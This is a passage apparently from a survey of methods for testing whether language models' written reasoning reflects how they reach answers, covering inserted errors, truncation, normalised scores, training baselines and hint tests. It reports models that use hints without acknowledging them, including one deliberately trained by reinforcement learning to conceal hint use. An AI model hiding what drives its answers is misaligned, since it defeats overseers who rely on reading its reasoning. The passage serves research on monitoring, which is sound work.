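Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, directly compared a model's internal states with and without the trace, again using questions where the answer was the same both times. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that researchers can treat as concepts. Removing the features that were active in both runs lowered the answer's probability far more than removing other features did. So when an answer doesn't change, the two runs may share some of the same internal processing.

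However, the amount of overlap was a poor guide to how much it affected the answer. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues also found that important shared concepts did not always appear in the written trace. They read the features at the point where the model gives its answer, so some of the overlap may reflect the answer rather than the reasoning behind it.

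### Three responses to an inserted error

Tests that insert a mistake have a further problem, because a model can keep its answer for very different reasons. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, give the example of a trace in which a shopper has 5 apples, buys 3 more, and ends up with 8. They change the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12, delete the rest of the trace, and let the model continue. It can respond in three ways:

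- It can ignore the error and write that the shopper has 8 apples.
- It can correct the error openly, for instance by pointing out that the problem says 3 and not 7.
- It can carry the error forward and answer 12.

The match rate depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't distinguish between ignoring the error and correcting it. If the model corrects the error, the text shows how it reached 8, but if it ignores the error, its answer of 8 contradicts the text and something outside the trace must have produced it. A model that carefully checks its work would therefore get the same poor score as one whose trace has no effect on its answer.

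Jia and Mu's main experiment used Google's Gemma-2-9B on three sets of questions: GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems, MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace. Some edits changed a number or an operation, and others changed a claim in words, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong option. This gave 21,238 continuations, which a language model helped to sort into the three responses:

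| Questions | Accuracy before edits (%) | Ignored (%) | Corrected (%) | Carried forward (%) | Match rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 96.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 | 77.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 | 59.1 |

The match rate here includes every case in which the model did not carry the error forward. On GSM8K, the model ignored the error in almost all of these cases. On MMLU, it corrected the error in nearly half of them, at least according to the language model's labels.

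Those labels are not very reliable. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge's instructions, the proportion of unchanged answers labelled as ignored errors ranged from 4% to 89%. Much of the difficulty comes from models that silently return to the right number, which could count as either correcting the error or ignoring it. Two people also labelled 500 of the responses. They always agreed with each other on whether the model had carried the error forward, and their labels matched the study's in 96% of cases. When the comparison covered all three kinds of response (carrying the error forward, correcting it and ignoring it), the match fell to 76%, mostly because the judge had labelled as corrections what the people labelled as ignored errors. The correction rates in the table are therefore probably too high.

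Gemma carried errors forward more often on harder questions. Each of the five kinds of verbal edit succeeded more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. When Jia and Mu changed numbers, the model carried 3.9% of the errors forward on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard.

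Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of edit, but the kind of edit can matter more than this suggests. On the same multi-step arithmetic, the language model carried forward 64.5% of the numerical errors but only 18.6% of the verbal ones. An edit that doesn't affect what the model is calculating may have little effect on the answer, even if the model relies on its trace.

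The model was also more likely to carry forward an error inserted early in the reasoning (33.5% across all questions) than one inserted late (22.5%), partly because a late error leaves more of the correct working in place.

The study's carried-forward rate of 44% for BIG-Bench Hard also needs correcting, because automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample labeled by humans, the rate was 24%. The human-labeled rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the trend remains but is less steep.

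Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar trend, carrying forward 12% of errors on GSM8K, 63% on MMLU and 66% on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had the highest early-answering scores in the *CASE* figures, carried forward only 5%, 3% and 17%. It appears to depend heavily on its trace when the trace is cut, but very little when errors are inserted. A model that uses its reasoning and also checks it could produce both results. However, the two studies edited different kinds of text. Jia and Mu altered the write-up that follows the model's long reasoning, and kept only write-ups with at least four steps.

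Jia and Mu accept that a model can ignore an error and still have written a faithful trace, because their method measures only the trace's effect on the answer. They also measure difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so difficulty depends partly on how capable the model is. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises a related concern about dependence scores.

### Text that the model would not have written

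Perturbation tests can give a model off-distribution text, meaning text that differs from what the model learned from or meets in use. In normal use, a trace does not stop halfway through an argument or consist of a row of dots. One of Jia and Mu's edited traces says that the Golgi apparatus is a cell's main site of energy production, an error that a capable model usually would not make. nostalgebraist objects that a model's response to such text may reveal little about the traces it writes for itself.

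The objection applies whether or not the answer changes. Strange text might change the answer by confusing the model, which would make the trace look more faithful than it is. The model might also detect that the text is wrong and override it, as in the Paris example, which would make a faithful trace look as if it had no effect on the answer.

In one of Cox and colleagues' tests, the perturbation itself probably confused the model. On the sports questions, replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's correct answers. But the model was right on 89.0% of questions with reasoning and 77.8% with a prompt designed for answering without it. Even if the model, without reasoning, correctly answered all of the 11.0% it got wrong with reasoning, it would still be right both ways on 66.8% of questions. That is 75% of the questions it got right with reasoning, so losing the reasoning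 should have changed at most about 25% of those answers. The ellipsis itself probably caused many of the other changes, perhaps because it clashed with the worked examples in the prompt, all of which contained reasoning. The 52% comes from only 50 answers, but chance does not easily explain so large a gap.

Researchers can reduce the problem by making their edits less strange. When Cox and colleagues created misleading traces, they told GPT-5 to change as little as possible, keep the original style and length, and avoid stating the answer. Ye and colleagues' limits on the length and predictability of inserted errors serve the same purpose.

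It also helps to compare the edit with one that is equally disruptive but unrelated to the reasoning. Cox and colleagues did this for activations by pushing them in an unrelated direction. At high strength, this push changed about half of the answers, as random guessing between two options would. Without that comparison, someone could have mistaken general disruption for evidence about the model's early answer.

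Jia and Mu offer two replies. They found that words unique to the inserted error reappeared more often when the model carried the error forward than when it ignored it, which suggests that the model was using the content of the edit and not just being disrupted by it. They also point out that models increasingly work from text they did not write, such as search results, the output of other software, or another model's reasoning. A test with inserted errors imitates those situations reasonably well, but it is a poor imitation of a model reading its own unedited trace, and Jia and Mu describe their edits as unnatural by design.

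### Do the tests agree with human readers?

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared perturbation tests with human judgements of individual traces. They collected more than 1,000 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Two specialists labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The researchers then treated an unchanged answer as a sign of an unfaithful trace and checked how often this matched the specialists' labels.

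They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. These are the lowest and highest values across the four models:

| Test | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.54 | −0.15 to 0.28 |
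| Removing steps | −0.08 to 0.15 | −0.16 to 0.29 | −0.03 to 0.41 | −0.16 to 0.46 |
| Early answering | −0.15 to 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.34 | −0.04 to 0.21 |

Agreement was mostly weak, and sometimes worse than chance. Shen and colleagues suggest that an edit is informative only when it changes a step that the answer depends on. Algebra problems have many such steps, which would explain why adding mistakes did best on AQuA. In factual questions, the edited step is often a side remark. But even on AQuA, agreement was strong for only some of the models.

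The human labels have problems too. The specialists could read the question, the trace and the answer, but they had no access to the model's internal process. They looked for visible flaws, most often skipped steps and explanations that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others. In one example, a model correctly says that the word "coma" never stood for a longer phrase. The specialists marked the trace as unfaithful because it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. That is a fair complaint about the writing, but it doesn't establish how the model reached its answer. The smoothness or completeness of a trace doesn't show whether it affected the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here too.

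Language models that read the whole trace and judged its faithfulness agreed with the specialists better, with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.59 on LogiQA. But their instructions defined unfaithfulness much as the specialists' guidelines did, so some of this agreement comes from applying the same criteria to the same text. The low scores for perturbation tests show that these tests and readers pick out different traces, but not which is closer to the truth. Shen and colleagues leave checking their labels against the models' internal processes to future work.

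## Why can two models score differently when neither is more faithful?

A match rate can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how accurately the trace describes the model's process. Lanham and colleagues relied on match rates in 2023 when they reported that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. Researchers still repeat the claim. For example, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a paper about the importance of individual reasoning steps, cites their study as evidence that traces may be unfaithful, particularly in larger models.

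### Larger models and easier sums

Lanham and colleagues measured how often Anthropic assistants, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, gave a different answer after the full trace than they gave without reasoning. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On most tasks, changes became steadily rarer from the smaller of these models to the larger.

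Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters also usually changed their answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model did. That model looked the most faithful in the series on every task except AQuA and LogiQA. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models could not yet use written reasoning, since it gave them little or no gain in accuracy. They concluded that a model seems to reason faithfully on a task only if its ability falls within a certain range, and that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

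This conclusion was checked on addition problems, where the difficulty could be controlled. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. The match rate rose with model size on every version of the task. A model of any given size also had a higher match rate on easier problems, so by this measure the same model reasons less faithfully when it has fewer numbers to add.

Lanham and colleagues' explanation is that a model may already be able to answer confidently without its trace. Scores on a single task changed with model size, which counts against another idea they considered, that some tasks, such as logic questions, inherently tie the answer to the reasoning.

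Some arithmetic shows how tightly skill limits the score. Let a be a model's accuracy without a trace and b its accuracy with one. Two correct answers to the same multiple-choice question must be the same answer, so the trace can change an answer only if at least one of the two is wrong. It follows that:

|b − a| ≤ share of answers changed ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

The 175-billion-parameter model was right on 96% of ARC Easy questions both with and without a trace. Its traces could therefore change at most 8% of its answers, even if every trace perfectly recorded how the model worked. On AQuA, it was right 28% of the time without a trace and 43% with one, so its traces must have changed at least 15% of its answers and could have changed all of them.

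The size result is still useful. Someone who wants to oversee a model by reading its traces has good reason to prefer tasks that the model cannot do without them, and larger models have fewer such tasks. The result shows that larger models depended less on their traces, but not that those traces described their reasoning less accurately.

### A preference for one letter

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on models that anyone can download. They used Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, FLAN-T5 models from 77 million parameters up to the related 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2, and Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained with DPO. They kept the eight tasks and, as far as possible, the prompts from 2023. They measured the match rate at 0% of the trace and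 called it unfaithfulness.

In the Llama 2 family, they found that reasoning became less faithful as the models grew. Their detailed results show where this happened:

| Task | Match rate, 7B (%) | Match rate, 70B (%) | Accuracy without trace, 7B (%) | Accuracy without trace, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 76 | 91 | 76 | 93 |
| ARC Challenge | 65 | 77 | 57 | 78 |
| OpenBookQA | 61 | 74 | 58 | 80 |
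| HellaSwag | 55 | 66 | 50 | 74 |
| LogiQA | 51 | 59 | 34 | 42 |
| TruthfulQA | 54 | 60 | 28 | 46 |
| MMLU | 59 | 56 | 50 | 53 |
| AQuA | 40 | 37 | 30 | 28 |

On six tasks, the larger model was clearly better at answering without a reasoning trace, and its match rate was higher. On MMLU and AQuA, it was barely better without a trace, and its match rate was slightly lower, though chance could explain the drop. Larger size seems to have raised the match rate only on tasks where it also improved the answers given without a trace.

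The Pythia models showed the same V-shaped pattern as the Anthropic models, but the most faithful model had around 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend on their own.

The smallest Pythia model's results explain much of the left side of the V. On ARC Easy, it gave the same answer with and without a trace 99% of the time, as a model that completely ignored its reasoning would. But it got only 26% of the questions right, about what guessing would give, because it chose the same letter for nearly every question. This is easy to see on TruthfulQA, where the standard version always lists the correct answer first. Without reasoning, the model scored 100% in that order and 26% after Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options.

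A match rate near 100% can therefore come from a model that knows the answer or from one that barely understands the question and keeps choosing the same letter. Outsiders could not test Anthropic's smaller models, so it is unknown whether they also favoured particular letters. The addition problems, which have no lettered options, offer a hint. On those, the match rate rose with model size throughout, without the high values that small models showed on most of the multiple-choice tasks. This fits the idea that a letter preference produced part of the V-shaped curve, although Lanham and colleagues had to leave out their two smallest models because those often failed to give a number.

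On addition, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had the lowest match rate for both two-digit and three-digit problems. The most faithful size therefore did not increase with difficulty, although the 2023 explanation predicts that it should. Bentham and colleagues point out that three model sizes may be too few to detect such a shift.

### What the normalised score rewards

To correct for letter preference, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a trace, shuffling the options in between. The normaliser, N, is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter both times. They then divided the original score by it:

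normalised unfaithfulness = match rate ÷ N

A model that always picks A has an N of 1, because shuffling the options makes no difference to it. A model that follows the content of the options behaves very differently. If there are four options, a random shuffle leaves its preferred option under the same letter about a quarter of the time, so its N is about 0.25. These are the scores that the formula gives to four imaginary models:

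| Model | Match rate | N | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Follows the content, and the trace changes half of its answers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Nearly always right, with or without a trace | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 |

Dividing by the normaliser leaves the fixed-letter model's score unchanged and multiplies the accurate model's score by four. This happens to any highly accurate model, because the correct answer's letter changes when the options are reordered. Accuracy therefore affects the score through both the match rate and the normaliser.

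This follows from the formula, but Bentham and colleagues don't say it. They write that the small models' high scores become low after normalising, but by the formula as printed, a fixed-letter model's score stays near 1 and looks low only next to the scores of better models, which have gone up. The formula doesn't rescale the results to between 0 and 1, but multiplying every score by the same constant wouldn't change how they correlate with accuracy.

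The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. That model's trace changes half of its answers, while the trace of the model that always picks A changes none, yet the normalised score ranks the always-A model as more faithful. Bentham and colleagues recommend the normalised score as a more accurate picture than the original. It does expose letter preference, but it is a poor way to rank models by how much they use their reasoning.

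Bentham and colleagues' best-known result is that the normalised score correlates strongly with accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another can account for, from 0 to 1. Across the models and tasks, R² between accuracy and the original score was 0.025. After normalising, it was 0.74, with more accurate models looking less faithful. They took this as a reason to doubt that the metric measures faithfulness at all, and their paper's title comes from this result.

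Another of their experiments suggests that the division doesn't explain the whole correlation. In it, they skipped the division, shuffled the options into different orders for the two conditions and counted how often the model chose the same content. The smallest Pythia model's match rate on ARC Easy fell from 99% to 25%, and R² with accuracy was even higher, at 0.862. The two methods agree because, in the first, second and fourth rows of the table, the normalised score is about four times what this simpler method would give.

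So the link with accuracy is mostly real. Models with a strong letter preference had flattened the trend because they combined very high match rates with chance-level accuracy. Once a method stops counting repeated letters as agreement, it mainly measures agreement on content, which rises with accuracy because two correct answers always agree.

Bentham and colleagues also suggest why capable models need their traces less. A large model may already store the knowledge in the written steps in its parameters, and may use it whether or not it writes the steps out. In their slides for *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they ask whether larger models' reasoning is less faithful or whether current methods can't find evidence of its faithfulness, and we can't tell which from the match rate alone.

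### Easy and hard questions

The models in these studies are old and mostly wrote short traces. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It used a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

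Boppana and colleagues used early answering, a probe and a monitor to find out, partway through a trace, which answer the model would finally give. The probe was a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations. The monitor was a separate language model used to check whether the text so far had indicated an answer. If the probe can identify the answer long before the monitor can, the model is still writing as though the question were open when its activations already point to a conclusion. They call this performative reasoning.

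On MMLU, the probe and early answering both identified the final answer well above chance from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, with a value near 0 meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

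The probe probably read the model's answer rather than solving the questions itself, because a probe that the researchers trained in the same way on random labels did little better than chance. A bigger weakness is that the researchers told the monitor to reply "N/A" if in doubt, which probably made it slow to name an answer and widened the gap. But this instruction applied equally to both sets of questions, so it doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger on the easy ones.

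The same model therefore gets very different scores depending on the questions. Jia and Mu found a similar effect of difficulty when they inserted errors. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident before DeepSeek-R1 began to reason. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe first favoured the answer for an older version of the language, then switched after the model noted the difference between versions. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a plain-language summary from the company where most of the researchers work, adds that "performative" does not mean the model is being deceptive.

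Difficulty also depends on the model. When Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models on MMLU, the probe was less accurate at the start of the trace, and the gap between the probe and the monitor was smaller. They suggest that small models find the same questions harder, so they have to work out more of the answer in writing. The trend was uneven, since the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. The small models also differ from the full DeepSeek-R1 in training, because they learned to reason by imitating its output, while R1 went through reinforcement learning.

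Boppana and colleagues also found that early answering, which forces an answer partway through the trace, was much less accurate in the smaller models than reading the answer with the probe. They think the abrupt cut gives small models off-distribution text. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, early answers even became less accurate in the second half of the trace. A model that handles interruption badly will change its answer more often when the test cuts its trace, so it will appear to depend on its reasoning more than it does.

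### Longer traces and earlier answers

A score that summarises the whole curve, such as the AOC, also depends on how a model lays out its text. In the earlier four-sentence trace, the answer settles after the second sentence, which gives an AOC of 0.375. Suppose the model writes the same first two sentences but follows them with eight sentences of checking instead of two. The answer still settles after the second sentence, so the model needed the same text to reach it, but the AOC falls to 0.15.

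Traces vary widely in length, and a model that writes more long ones can get a different average score even if it uses the first few sentences in the same way as another model. Weighting each length by its share of the traces, as Lanham and colleagues did, doesn't remove this effect. Recent reasoning models can write a great deal after the answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

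Where the trace first states its answer affects the score even more. Suppose two models each write four sentences, and their no-reasoning answers match their final answers 40% of the time. For both models, the match rate stays at 40% until the text states the answer, then rises to 100%.

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States its answer last | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.525 |
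| States its answer first | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.075 |

The full trace changes the answer equally often in both models, but one AOC is seven times the other. Reasoning written after a stated answer can't have produced that answer, but it may still accurately describe how the model reached it, or it may be a check that found nothing wrong. Training a model to put its conclusion first would sharply lower its AOC without necessarily making its explanations less true.

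Comparing only the no-reasoning answer with the final answer avoids both problems because it leaves out everything in between. The result still depends on the model's skill, its preference for certain answer letters and the difficulty of the questions.

### Three kinds of training

All these influences make comparisons between models with different training hard to interpret. The most informative example is *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It compared three instruction-tuned models, which had learned from example responses and human feedback, with two reasoning models that had further reinforcement learning, and three distilled models. The distilled models had learned to reason by imitating the written output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The questions covered common sense, law school admission tests, short mysteries and other puzzles, and graduate-level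 science.

The trace changed the answer in 65% of cases for the distilled models, 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. If these rates measured faithfulness, they would suggest that imitation makes reasoning far more faithful and that reinforcement learning does not improve it.

The accuracy figures suggest something else. These are the results for three models of the same size on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options. The fourth column applies the limits set by accuracy, and the last two columns show how often the trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer, after a correction for random switching:

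| Model | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | Possible share of answers changed (%) | Acknowledged metadata hint (%) | Acknowledged professor hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 87 | 86 | 1–27 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 84 | 87 | 3–29 | 72 | 42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 19 | 86 | 67–95 | 41 | 33 |

All three models were about equally accurate with a trace. Without one, the distilled model did no better than chance, so its traces must have changed at least two-thirds of its answers. The accuracy figures alone guarantee that it scores far above the other two on this task.

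Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain that 19%. A much smaller instruction-tuned model, with 7 billion parameters, got 82% on the same questions without reasoning, and the distilled model itself got 86% on law school reading comprehension without reasoning. The distilled model may have had little practice at answering immediately, so asking it to do so failed on some kinds of question. In that case, the 65% reflects how badly the distilled models do on the no-reasoning half of the comparison. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that these models started out much less certain of their answers, which fits either explanation.

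The hint results are the clearest sign that the match rate does not always reflect faithfulness. The instruction-tuned and reasoning models changed their answers about equally often, but the instruction-tuned model almost never acknowledged the hint, while the reasoning model acknowledged the metadata hint 72% of the time. When QwQ-32B acknowledged a hint on the science questions, its confidence in the hinted answer was often high from the start and stayed there, so the trace mentioned the hint but had little visible effect on the answer. In some of the distilled models, the trace steadily raised the model's confidence in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

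Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked each model's confidence in its final answer through the trace. In the distilled models, confidence often jumped at the last step, and they took this to mean that the whole trace had been necessary. But the last step usually contains the answer, so the jump may partly reflect how the text is laid out.

They suggest two reasons why the distilled models might rely more on their traces. Learning from worked solutions may have taught these models widely applicable procedures, and they had no training on human preferences, which might otherwise have pushed them towards reasoning that people like to read. Both are reasonable guesses, but the comparison can't separate their effects. The groups differ in their training examples, feedback and reinforcement learning, and some of the models also had different pretraining. The instruction-tuned models always chose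 the most likely next token, while the others chose partly at random. Researchers can adjust a comparison for accuracy, but they can't adjust for every difference between models that were trained separately, especially when the developer hasn't published the details, as with QwQ-32B.

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but not the gain in skill that comes with size, and it can't show the effect of training that every member of the family has had. All the assistants that Lanham and colleagues compared had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers suspected that this mattered, because a base model, trained only to continue text, might follow its own written reasoning more closely, including any inserted mistakes. To find out, they would have had to run the same tests on the same model before the feedback training.

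## Why measure the untuned model first, and which model is the right baseline?

Lanham and colleagues suspected that pretrained models might show fewer signs of post-hoc reasoning than the assistant models they studied. They didn't test this, so we can't tell from their scores what effect the feedback training had.

Their assistant's early-answering AOC on MMLU was 0.12. Suppose the pretrained model would have scored 0.30 on the same questions. Then the answers came to depend much less on the trace during the later training. If the pretrained model would also have scored 0.12, the training changed nothing that this test detects. If it would have scored 0.05, the training strengthened the dependence. The assistant's score is the same in all three cases, because it is a sum:

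tuned score = untuned score + change during training

One measurement can't separate the two terms on the right. A company might fine-tune a model on legal questions and then find that 80% of its answers stay the same when the trace is removed. That may be a good reason not to rely on the traces, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed anything, since the figure could have been 80% beforehand.

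Comparing a model with an earlier copy of itself removes the differences in size, design and pretraining data that confuse comparisons between unrelated models. It leaves the differences that later training creates, such as higher accuracy or longer traces.

### What each baseline isolates

A model that has gone through several stages of training has several earlier versions, and each answers a different question:

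| Baseline | What the difference from the tuned model includes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | All of the post-training together | Often needs a different prompt and may write unusable traces |
| Model immediately before the training in question | Everything that this training changed | Mixes the ingredient under study with side effects, such as a new format |
| Control-tuned model | The ingredient under study | Only as good as the match between the two training runs |
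| Successive checkpoints | The change at each stage | Few developers release them |

For most before-and-after studies, the right baseline is the model as it was immediately before the training being studied. If researchers download a chat model and train it on maths problems, their untuned baseline is the original chat model, tested with the same questions and prompts as the trained one. If they used the pretrained model instead, they would attribute the effects of the developer's post-training to the maths problems.

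The choice can change a result a great deal, as Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inadvertently show. They put a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on a question if the argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer, and if no part of either response, with or without the argument, silently contradicts an earlier part. Questions count only if the flawed argument opposes the model's own reasoning. They ran this test on versions of two models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Olmo 3 7B, from different stages of training:

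| Version | MiMo: faithful (%) | MiMo: questions counted (%) | Olmo 3: faithful (%) | Olmo 3: questions counted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 69 | 65.9 | 42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1 | 74 | 61.4 | 70 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | 54 | – | – |
| Both | 46.3 | 72 | 50.9 | 73 |

MiMo's score fell by almost 14 points when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, but by less than one point when it started from the base model. Each figure is the effect of one training run on one starting model, not of reinforcement learning in general.

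For Olmo 3, the drop is 15 points from the base model but 10.5 from the fine-tuned model. Even the smaller drop is probably not due to reinforcement learning alone, because the public recipe for Olmo 3 Think puts preference training between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The base model is also a poor comparison because only 42% of the questions counted toward its score, so that score comes from a smaller and different set.

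The measure also has a problem, because the formula that Han and colleagues print counts a model as unfaithful when it openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original answer. Some of the drop could therefore come from better checking, although most failures across the twelve models in their main experiment involved unexplained contradictions.

"The pretrained model" can refer to more than one checkpoint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists three for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, all from before post-training. The first follows the main pretraining, the second follows a stage that adds instructions and reasoning traces, and the third follows training on long documents. The last two are unsuitable for researchers who want a model that has not been trained on written reasoning, although the developers call the third one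 the base model.

A model's name can also be misleading about which model it was trained from. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a long trace, but its developers fine-tuned it on the same reasoning examples as Olmo 3 Think before fine-tuning it on examples for Instruct. Its immediate predecessor is therefore a model already tuned on reasoning examples, not the base model.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. If predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 80% accurate with it, the explanation removes a third of the errors, so the score is 0.33. The second round of fine-tuning lowered this score for Instruct. Someone who compared the result with the base model would have measured both rounds together and could have missed the drop.

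Their scores otherwise rose through post-training, while the *RFEval* scores for Olmo 3 fell. The first study measured the explanation's value to an observer, and *RFEval* measured the model's response to a flawed argument. A suitable baseline shows how a score changed, but not whether it was the right score to use.

### Why the untuned model may not be enough

Training nearly always changes more than the researcher intended. A model trained on thousands of maths problems may learn new facts, a new answer layout, and a tendency to write longer or shorter traces. Comparing it with the untuned baseline measures only the combined effect of these changes.

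*Believe it or Not*, by Singhal and Kumar, gives an idea of how large these side effects can be. They used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma 3 1B chat model to exploit answer hints without mentioning them. The tuned model was right 98% of the time with a hint and 38% without one, and its traces never mentioned the hint. They then looked for new internal computation with a tool that reconstructs a model's activations. The tool was trained on the original Gemma, so it should fail wherever reinforcement learning had added new computation.

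It did fail in places, mostly in a few late layers. But the hint-specific change was about ten times smaller than the total change from training, and the tool couldn't distinguish reading hints from harmless changes in format. This ratio is for activations and may not apply to a perturbation score. Still, if a tuned model's match rate rises after training like this, the new format could easily be the cause.

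A control-tuned model helps because it goes through similar training without the ingredient under study. For Singhal and Kumar's model, a suitable control might be trained for the same number of steps on the same questions, without the hints. The control's score would include most of the effects of practice and format, so the remaining difference between the two models would be better evidence about the hints. The control must start from the same untuned model, and researchers still need that model's score. Without it, they could not tell whether the hint training had made one model worse or the ordinary training had made the other better.

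### Olmo 3 at four stages

In 2026 Arav Dhoot ran a hint test on four Olmo 3 checkpoints: the pretrained model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was the hardest to interpret, although it is the most tempting baseline because it comes before all the training that might have done harm.

Dhoot used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. To exclude questions that were too hard for the model, Dhoot kept only those it answered correctly at least twice in four attempts without a hint. The hint was a wrong answer in a block of metadata, beside an invented success rate of 0.73. Each checkpoint answered each question 20 times, for 2,000 runs per stage. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether the model had followed the hint and, if so, whether it had concealed this in its trace.

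| Checkpoint | How often it followed the hint | Concealment when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 1 run in 10 | Highest of the four |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Nearly twice as often | 0.43, the lowest |
| After preference training | Slightly less often | Above 0.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | Least often | About the same |

Post-training increased the disclosure of hints in the traces when the pretrained model is the baseline, but the later stages reduced it when the fine-tuned model is the baseline. The figures support both comparisons, but the first depends almost entirely on traces that contain no usable reasoning.

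Dhoot examined the runs in which the pretrained model had supposedly concealed the hint. The trace was empty in about 6% of them. In another 9%, the model gave its answer first and then wrote the reasoning. In the remaining 85%, it wrote tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question over and over, and never dealt with the metadata, so these traces omitted the hint along with everything else.

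These percentages add up to 100, so they cover every run the judge marked as concealing. If Dhoot had excluded malformed traces, the pretrained model's concealment would have dropped from the highest of the four to zero, or there would have been no runs left to score. Researchers who use a pretrained baseline should therefore report the number of usable traces alongside the score.

The prompts differed as well. A pretrained model has no chat format, so Dhoot presented the task as a document of worked exam solutions, with three solved examples before the real question. The later checkpoints didn't need this. In the versions Dhoot prints, the metadata in the pretrained model's prompt also describes the answer as complete and peer-reviewed, while the shorter example of the hint does not. If those lines appeared only in the pretrained model's prompt, its hint was also more persuasive.

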